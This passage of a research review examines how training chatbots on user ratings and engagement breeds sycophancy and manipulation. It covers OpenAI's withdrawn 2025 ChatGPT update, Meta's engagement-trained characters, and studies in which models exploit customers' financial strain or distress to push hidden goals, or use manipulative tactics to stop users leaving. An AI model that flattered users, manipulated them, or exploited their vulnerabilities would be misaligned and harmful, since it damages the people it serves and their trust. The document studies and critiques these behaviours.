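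Model size is a weaker objection, because harmful behaviour also emerged in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) compared with Llama's 8 billion. All four are small by current standards. A larger model would probably be better at recognising people, but it might also have stronger safety training to overcome, so the results could differ in either direction. Evidence from real products has to come from cases such as the ChatGPT update, trained partly on thumbs-up ratings, that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, or Meta's training of chat characters for engagement.

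### Manipulative language and its effects

Simulated users also can't show whether a manipulative reply would work on a person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's *propensity*, which is how often it uses manipulative techniques, separately from its *efficacy*, which is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a control group. The paper reports nine experiments at Google DeepMind on the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

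Participants rated their view of a question about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges, while the control group read information cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards everyone rated their view again and decided whether to commit to certain actions, including one that involved money. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every discussion. In one condition they told it to use particular manipulative techniques, and in another they told it only to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone.

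The model used manipulative techniques when told to, and it was able to change both beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used them did not consistently predict how much people changed, and results differed between topics and countries. Counting manipulative phrases in transcripts is therefore an unreliable way to estimate their effect on people. Measuring how much people changed is also an imperfect test of manipulation, because good arguments may have persuaded some of them, so Akbulut and colleagues call this measure persuasive efficacy.

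An experiment of this kind could still miss a chatbot that targets a small minority. If 2% of participants were gameable, that would be about 200 people, or roughly seven in each group of each experiment if the groups were equal in size. Even a large effect on seven people would barely change their group's average.

### Detecting manipulation of vulnerable customers

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, looked directly for targeting. The manipulation they studied comes from a business's hidden instructions to its assistant, not from training on ratings. In their opening example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no hidden goal, the assistant recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When instructed to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the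 voucher.

The researchers asked each of 15 models to choose between two options in 540 everyday situations. They kept the cases where a model clearly preferred one option, then made the other option the hidden goal. Each customer message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now." Two language models labelled the 619,600 replies, and people checked a sample of 300.

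A goal may make an assistant pushier with everyone, so the researchers measured targeting by

τ = (rise in exploitation with the vulnerable message) − (rise with the matched message)

where each rise compares replies written with and without the goal. If the goal raised exploitation from 2% to 20% with the vulnerable message and from 1% to 9% with the other, τ would be 18 − 8, or 10 percentage points.

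Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. In the nine open-source models, an openly stated goal raised the share of replies that pushed the chosen option from 13.9% to 54.1%. The targeting effect was 10.4 points for financial strain and 6.7 for distress. The models targeted customers who had nobody to talk to no more than others, and targeted those who admitted knowing little about the subject slightly less. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, so an assistant can largely resist such instructions.

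Jiang and colleagues then tested whether an outsider could detect the manipulation from the conversation alone. Detectors trained for the task identified exploitative replies with 79% accuracy, while general-purpose language models averaged at most 62%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, because half of the test replies were exploitative. The trained detectors were less accurate on kinds of vulnerability that weren't in their training data.

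On a real service, the balance between exploitative and ordinary replies would be very different. Suppose 200 of 10,000 replies are exploitative and a detector correctly classifies 79% of each kind. It catches 158 of the 200 but also flags 2,058 of the other 9,800, so only about 7% of its warnings are correct. The detector could help an auditor decide which conversations to read, but its warnings alone couldn't prove a case against a company.

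Auditors could instead send an assistant many pairs of messages that differ by one sentence and compare the replies. The two versions of Mateo are such a pair, and comparing the replies to them exposed the targeting immediately. But the method works only if the auditor thinks to vary the right detail, and someone testing a therapy chatbot is unlikely to vary the user's favourite colour.

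## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the chatbot had become too sycophantic. OpenAI explained what had happened in two reports, the brief *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds accounts from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

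### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The update changed GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April, they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

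The updated model flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI did not report whether any users' beliefs or behaviour changed, so the incident is better evidence of what the chatbot learned than of how it affected people.

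The version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The company kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

### Combining reward signals

OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good replies, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The result depends on the weight of each signal.

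The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but a simple version would be

reward = (1 − w) × primary signal + w × thumbs signal

where w is the weight on the new signal. In an invented example, a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9.

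| Weight on thumbs (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Training favours the candid answer when w is below 0.375. Above that, it favours the flattering answer, even though the primary signal still scores the candid one much higher.

Changes that look harmless separately can also cause harm together. Suppose engineers test two new signals, each with a weight of 0.2, that score these answers the same way thumbs do. If they add either signal alone, the candid answer wins by 0.14. If they add both, the primary signal's weight falls to 0.6 and the flattering answer wins by 0.02.

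OpenAI suspects that something similar happened. The update included changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's "early assessment", each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. The company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It also says that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect.

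OpenAI is more definite that the update added the thumbs signal and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. In its first report, OpenAI says plainly that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges users had liked. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal would be the most direct test, but OpenAI doesn't mention doing this in either report.

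### Do people reward agreement?

OpenAI's explanation holds only if users at least sometimes rate agreeable replies more highly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, a rival AI company, had already found evidence of this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They used a language model to label 15,000 pairs of replies for 23 features, then calculated which features predicted the reply people had chosen as the better of each pair. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful replies.

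The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its Claude 2 chatbot. For 266 common misconceptions, they compared the model's scores for a correction and for a reply that agreed convincingly with the user's mistake. The agreeing reply scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually outscored the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

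Optimising against this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. Some sycophancy existed before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be its only cause.

Agreement isn't always a fault, since the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account when they examined three sets of human preference data at Meta. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

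However, some results differed widely from the average. For users' mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on replies to their own questions, but −2.3 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values, with paid or recruited annotators in five countries. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three datasets to ChatGPT's thumbs data, because the person who asks the question also judges the answer. These results support OpenAI's explanation for some kinds of conversation, but they don't show that users reward flattery in general.

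Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This evidence is stronger than what OpenAI had reported about memory.

### Why the checks didn't stop the launch

Before a launch, OpenAI runs *offline tests*, which score a model's replies to prepared sets of prompts. The tests covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the update's results generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems.

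The safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. A sincere request for an opinion on a bad business plan fits neither category. OpenAI also had tests for deception and false information, but used them more to track progress than to block launches.

Expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, came closest to catching the problem. Some told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and that the team set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

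OpenAI overruled the testers because of the A/B tests, in which a small number of users had tried the new model. The company compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new model's replies and were more likely to come back daily.

These tests couldn't expose the fault because they relied on the same kind of approval as the training. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on those ratings produces more flattery, and an A/B test that counts them records an improvement. In the invented example, such a test would record only the scores of 0.4 for candour and 0.9 for flattery. Adding more users would make the comparison more precise but still misleading. The company needed a measure that flattery doesn't raise, such as an independent check of whether a sample of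 replies gave sound advice.

The average results of an A/B test can also hide serious harm to a small minority, like the gameable users in Williams and colleagues' simulations. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about seven people in a test of 10,000.

Once everyone had the update, ChatGPT's most vocal users quickly complained about the flattery. Users can explain in a written complaint what is wrong with a reply, whereas a thumbs-up records only that someone liked it.

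### Sycophancy tests since the incident

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and there is good evidence that it has. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports offline sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 and 0.040 for the two main GPT-5 models, where lower is better. In early live tests, the faster GPT-5 model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

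Some of the offline improvement is to be expected, since the model was trained to lower a sycophancy score. The live figures are better evidence because they come from a random sample of real replies, though they still depend on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy. GPT-4o remained available until February 2026, when Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model.

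In October 2025 OpenAI also reported that work with mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%. It then added tests of mental health and *emotional reliance*, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, to its standard safety review. For GPT-5.5 Instant, a default ChatGPT model released in 2026, OpenAI also looked for such problems during live experiments, so these now measure more than user approval. It found no increase in the problems.

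OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a newer method, in which the new model rewrites the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI used it to predict that unacceptable replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. When OpenAI checked the method on an existing model, the estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The method could reveal that a new model flatters people in familiar situations, but it can't show how someone would change over weeks of talking to that model, because the user's messages are fixed.

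Anthropic's results varied greatly with the test it used. In simulated conversations lasting dozens of exchanges, its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1. In late 2025 Anthropic also tested whether they could change course partway through real conversations that older models had begun. Opus 4.5 did so appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic hadn't selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction.

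Haiku did best because Anthropic had trained it to push back more, which could feel excessive to users. Similarly, in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more likely to be too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Developers need to measure both faults, since a chatbot could get a perfect score on a sycophancy test by criticising everything.

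Automated graders can also reintroduce the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with graders told to emphasise values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with graders that played those values down. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to cause this, so the result shows that graders can cause sycophancy but not how often they do.

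### The power to block a launch

OpenAI also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. This addresses the decision that went wrong in April, but outsiders can hardly check whether OpenAI has kept the promise. No public account appears to describe a launch blocked on these grounds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass even before internal use, but OpenAI introduced them mainly because the model could carry out cyberattacks.

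The commercial pressure to overrule testers remains. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Training for long-term well-being

In its first report, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that by August 2025 the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, but it didn't describe those measures. OpenAI also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Yet one of the results in favour of the April update was that people returned daily more often. People may come back because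 a chatbot solved their problem, or because they have come to depend on its reassurance.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant should carry out their requests, think through problems with them or challenge them as a coach would. The assistant would briefly explain its disagreements, and users could overrule it. Days or weeks later, the company would ask willing users about outcomes such as regret or progress towards their goals. It would use the answers at first to evaluate the assistant, and to train it once researchers had validated them.

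The paper gives the example of someone who repeatedly asks for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Telling them once that the other person is probably busy may do no harm, but repeating it for weeks could delay an honest look at the relationship, even though each reply might get a good rating.

A follow-up survey gives one result for what may be hundreds of replies, without showing which of them mattered. Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with this:

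- Score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. This is the cheapest option, but researchers would have to check that the scores predict real outcomes.
- Train a second model to predict the eventual outcome from the conversation so far, and use its predictions to reward individual replies.
- Compare whole conversations by how they turned out. This is the most expensive option, because the company has to wait for the outcomes.

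As an example of the second option, suppose the predicted chance that a user will be glad they had the conversation starts at 50%, then moves to 55%, 45% and 70% after three replies. If each reply's reward is the change it causes in this prediction, the rewards are 0.05, −0.10 and 0.25. They add up to 0.20, the overall rise, so the assistant gains no extra reward by raising the prediction and then letting it fall again. But if the prediction model has learned the wrong standard for a good outcome, every reward will reflect that mistake.

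Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that follow-ups could be unreliable or invade privacy, and that an assistant trained this way could become paternalistic. They would limit data collection and let users choose the mode, but they accept that defaults and labels can still steer people. The paper reports no trial of such a mode.

### When the user has changed

Waiting before asking for a rating helps if the consequences are clear by then and the person still judges them by the same standards. Someone who opened the soggy cereal cafe on ChatGPT's advice might give that advice a low rating after a year of losses.

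Measuring users' satisfaction later helps less if the chatbot has changed their standards or beliefs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. He would probably have given it a good rating in a satisfaction survey for as long as he believed this. Training on later satisfaction resembles the "final reward" objective in Carroll and colleagues' formal model, which can favour changing people so that they approve afterwards. Such training could reward dependence more than thumbs ratings do, because dependence takes time to develop.

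Anderson and colleagues' proposal is safer than using satisfaction alone because it includes other outcomes, but several of these also rely on the user's own judgement. If a chatbot has persuaded someone to cut off their friends, that person may not regret it. Records of sleep, debt or contact with other people depend less on what the user thinks of the chatbot, but collecting them is more intrusive and someone has to decide which matter.

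A company could also ask users at the start what they hope to achieve, then compare their later answers with those goals. It wouldn't have to hold people to their original goals, but it could investigate how any mismatch came about. If it also randomly assigned willing users to the new mode or the ordinary one, it could see whether mismatches were more common in one group. It would need to follow up people who had stopped using the assistant, because they may have the most to regret.

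## Meta's chat characters trained for engagement

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the language model behind these characters through 15 versions, with the stated goal of increasing engagement. Companies rarely publish this much detail about such a system. Meta intended people to use the product more, whereas OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings as one signal among several and got more flattery than it wanted.

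### An earlier experiment at Chai Research

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used these people's behaviour as a reward. The company started with a small language model fine-tuned on novels, then trained a reward model on millions of past replies to predict how a user would react to a new one. Without changing the chatbot itself, the app had it write four replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score.

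In a live test on new users, the researchers compared three reward models against a baseline with no reward model. Retention here means the share of users still chatting on the thirtieth day.

| What the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
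| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Other versions of the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%. But in this test, the reward model that lengthened them most had the smallest effect on retention, so two measures of engagement can rank reward models differently. Asking for a different reply is a fairly clear sign of dissatisfaction, which may be why avoiding such requests brought more people back. Irvine and colleagues assume that people stay because they enjoy the conversation. They didn't measure users' mood or well-being, so they can't rule out that some people returned out of habit or loneliness.

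### One training cycle at Meta

Meta's engineers wanted to increase how much people used the characters over a week, but no formula links the wording of a reply to a week of use. They therefore worked in small steps, which Nie and colleagues compare to climbing a mountain whose shape is known only near the climber. Each cycle went roughly as follows:

1. **Collect conversations.** The engineers take recent conversations with the current version, filter out private or unsafe material, and choose a varied sample. No character can supply more than 3% of it.
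2. **Rank replies.** Trained annotators read the character's description and the conversation so far, then choose the more engaging of two replies. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.
3. **Train reward models.** These learn to predict which reply the annotators would choose.
4. **Update the chat model.** Candidate models write several replies to each message, and the program keeps the best one if its score is high enough. The chat model learns to imitate these replies, then goes through reinforcement learning.
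5. **Test the new version.** For seven days, randomly chosen users get the new version and others keep the current one.

The main reward model gives each reply a score, r. Its training minimises

−log σ(r(chosen reply) − r(rejected reply))

where σ is the same function that turned scores into probabilities in Kalimeris and colleagues' model. A reply that scores 1 point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being the annotators' choice.

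The reinforcement learning is myopic, because it takes a fixed conversation and improves only the last reply. But the engineers also used week-long A/B tests to choose between training methods. For example, they switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm after it raised engagement in a test. This second kind of selection could favour slower kinds of influence, as in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, though it is much weaker because Meta compared a handful of models instead of hundreds.

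When the engineers trained the same model on conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones, those with the latest version led to 10.6% more engagement by one of their two measures. Training on old conversations can also reproduce unwanted features of their style. In one experiment, the engineers hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't favour them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training because the chat model copied the style of earlier messages.

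### Breadth and depth

Nie and colleagues define two measures of engagement. *Breadth* is the average share of days in the test on which a user engages with the characters. *Depth* is the average amount of engagement over the whole test, such as the number of messages sent, among users who engage at all:

breadth = average over all users of (active days / days in the test)

depth = total engagement / number of users with any engagement

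In an invented example, four people have access to the characters for a week. They use them on seven, three, one and zero days, and send 140, 30, 10 and 0 messages. Breadth is 11/28, or 39%, and depth is 180/3, or 60 messages. If the third person stops using them, the group sends fewer messages and breadth falls to 36%, but depth rises to 85. A version can therefore increase depth by driving away people who use it only a little, so a rise in depth is more convincing if breadth hasn't fallen.

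Meta launched the characters publicly in July 2024 and deployed eight more versions by the following spring. The table shows how each version changed engagement in its A/B test. The last two columns show how often a reward model rated the new version's replies above the previous version's, first for conversations with ordinary users and then for internal ones with staff and contractors.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
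|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, according to Nie and colleagues' figures. They say seven did, but breadth fell slightly with version 8. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) made statistically significant gains on both.

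Pictures, as well as better conversation, raised engagement. Version 9 could create them on request, and version 10 could send them without being asked, which the researchers call the main source of version 10's gain. If the test of version 13 used version 12 as its baseline, part of the 19.4% gain only made up for the earlier loss. A week is also too short to show whether the increase in use lasted once people were used to a new version.

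### How version 12 failed

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic, but breadth barely changed and depth fell. The fall in depth was small but statistically significant (95% confidence interval: −5.6% to −0.2%).

The researchers attribute this to the chat model overfitting to the reward model, a case of over-optimisation. A reward model is most reliable on replies similar to those that annotators have ranked. As training moves the chat model further from such replies, it produces more that the reward model overrates. The low win rate on internal traffic was a sign of this, because replies that were really more engaging should have done well in both sets of conversations.

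Meta's reward models also became outdated quickly. One trained on rankings up to mid-November 2024 was tested on a later batch, which annotators had made while chatting with the characters. It predicted their choices only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward model whose training included that batch reached 67%.

After version 12, the engineers decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%, and to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. The evidence for the 65% ceiling is weak, because versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on user traffic and still increased engagement substantially. Version 14 exceeded the ceiling after the engineers had adopted it, although Nie and colleagues say versions 13 to 15 complied with it.

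Version 12 stands out more clearly in the gap between the win rates, which was 27 percentage points, compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. But one failure is not enough to establish how large a gap is dangerous.

### Why the engineers didn't reward user signals directly

The engineers also trained models to predict how users would react to a reply. The reactions included continuing the conversation within ten minutes, adding a heart or a thumbs-up, and giving a thumbs-down. Nie and colleagues concluded that these models were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

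- People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. The model therefore learns to score flattering goodbyes highly, which the researchers compare to ChatGPT's sycophancy.
- People tend to rate a final answer but not the clarifying question that made it possible, so the model favours long answers over questions.
- A reaction to the latest reply partly reflects how the user felt about earlier ones. The model can predict it from the mood of the conversation without judging the reply.
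- Positive reactions are more common in some kinds of conversation than others. The model can raise its accuracy by recognising, for instance, a romantic role-play.

Another team at Meta did train on such a signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded Meta AI, the company's general assistant, for replies likely to receive a heart from users. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, and tried two weights for it in a live test.

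With the higher weight, the number of hearts rose by 28%. Only about one message in a thousand had received a heart before, so this was roughly 28 more per 100,000 messages. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get a heart. The assistant also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone typing nonsense.

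The assistant's helpfulness score fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users seldom react warmly to being refused. Removing such examples from its training data helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

Nie and colleagues still used two of their signals, the predicted chances that a user would continue and would give a thumbs-up. The program used these as extra scores when choosing which replies the chat model should imitate. This puts less pressure on the chat model than a direct reward would, because the program can pick only from replies written by existing models, and the annotators' preferences still provide the main score. But selection can have large effects. Chai's app increased retention by selection alone, and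 Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbots became harmful after repeated training on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

When someone wants to leave, thumbs-up ratings favour a warm goodbye, while a score for continuing the conversation favours any reply that stops them from going. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found replies that try to keep the user from leaving in an audit of six companion apps, using a language model to play users who chatted briefly and then said goodbye. Among 1,200 replies, it identified six manipulative tactics, such as implying that the chatbot would be hurt or carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. The audit doesn't show whether training for engagement caused these replies, but such training would favour them.

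### What an engagement test can miss

Meta's engineers recognised version 12 as a failure because people used it less. Their other warning sign, the gap between the two win rates, also depends on reward models that predict which replies annotators will find engaging. Neither sign would reveal a harmful change in users that makes them chat more. If a character led lonely people to spend their evenings with it instead of calling their friends, both breadth and depth could rise. Annotators see only one conversation at a time, so they probably wouldn't notice the change either.

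Harmful conversations can also be long. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest. It isn't clear from the logs whether romance prolonged the conversations or people who were already deeply involved became romantic. These users also weren't typical, since the researchers recruited people who reported harm. Still, a measure like depth would count their long conversations as a success.

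Nie and colleagues name well-being as one focus of conversations with the characters, but they don't report any measure of it, or whether users came to rely on the characters or spent less time with other people. They did track needless refusals, emotional tone, preachiness and how well characters followed instructions. Meta also used automatic safety checks and had testers try to provoke unsafe replies before each release. All of these assess the replies rather than their effects on users. Some could discourage useful advice, because a character that urged someone to log off and see a friend might count as preachy.

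None of this shows that the characters harmed people. Higher engagement may mean that many users had more fun or felt less alone, and some developers argue that it is a reasonable proxy for benefit. *SAGE* (2026) describes how the developers of Ash, a mental health chatbot, choose between versions of its instructions mainly by how many users return the next day. They argue that clinical questionnaires burden users, that too many users drop out, and that people who use Ash more also see their symptoms of depression improve more.

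That association could arise because people who are getting better keep using the app. But Ash's developers also reject any version that does worse on tests of safety or sycophancy, even if it brings people back. Nie and colleagues describe safety checks but no test for sycophancy or dependence. This omission matters more for a companion than for most products, because *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to lower well-being later.

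Meta already assigns users to versions at random, so it could survey some people in each group over several months about loneliness and time spent with friends. It would also need a group without access to the characters, like the group in PEARL that received no messages, to detect harm that every version causes.

### Criticism and Meta's changes

There appears to be no detailed public critique of *CharacterFlywheel*, nor any later response from Meta about its users' well-being. Criticism of the characters themselves is older. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal chatbot policies had allowed inappropriate conversations with children. Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) includes the argument that companies have a commercial reason not to let a chatbot remind people that it isn't real, because such reminders could reduce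 engagement.

Robert Mahari of Stanford University noted in the same article that the victim in the Reuters case was an adult. He argued that anyone who is lonely may be vulnerable to a companion with no needs of its own, and worried that policymakers would focus on age limits.

Meta's best-known changes since then concern age. According to Fox News' *Meta reportedly building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg*, the company announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to block particular characters or turn off their children's private chats with them. In January 2026 it announced that teenagers would lose all access to the characters. These measures don't change what the characters' training rewards, and adults can still use the characters. In April 2026, The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* reported that Meta was exploring a new set of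 characters, including photorealistic ones that people could talk to in real time.

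## Randomised trials of how chat assistants change their users

In the past two years, researchers have begun to look for changes in users that engagement tests miss. They randomly assign people to chatbots that behave differently, then ask them, for instance, how they judge a quarrel or whom they would turn to for advice. Several of these trials are about sycophancy, which training ChatGPT on users' ratings had helped to produce.

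### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models approved of something a user had done or planned to do. They report that the models approved 49% more often than people did. If people approve 39% of the time, this could mean that models approve 58% of the time (a relative increase of 49%) or 88% (a gap of 49 percentage points).

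The paper doesn't say which, but its results for three sets of prompts point to percentage points.

| Prompts | Approval by people | Approval by models | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 87% | 48 |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% | 51 |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts | Not given | 47% | 47 |

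The last column averages 49 if the missing human figure counts as zero. The 51% in the second row can't come from a relative increase, because any percentage increase on zero is still zero. The models therefore approved more than twice as often as people did on ordinary requests for advice.

The figures for the first and third sets cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. For a typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice. The earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), explains that the models had to give one of two verdicts on the Reddit posts. A model that answered at random would have approved about half the time, so the 51% doesn't show by itself that models favour the user. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models that are now old.

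### One conversation about a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants read about a dispute, imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of that person's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

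Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how the group that received approval differed from the one that received disapproval.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
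| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the experiment where people discussed their own conflicts, but it was the most realistic of the three. Nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct. But the chatbot's instructions set its position regardless of the facts, and people's judgements still moved towards that position.

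In the live chat, people rated the approving chatbot's replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this intention to return. The experiments didn't follow people to see whether they returned or apologised. The nearest measure of behaviour comes from messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read disapproval apologised or admitted fault in these messages, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

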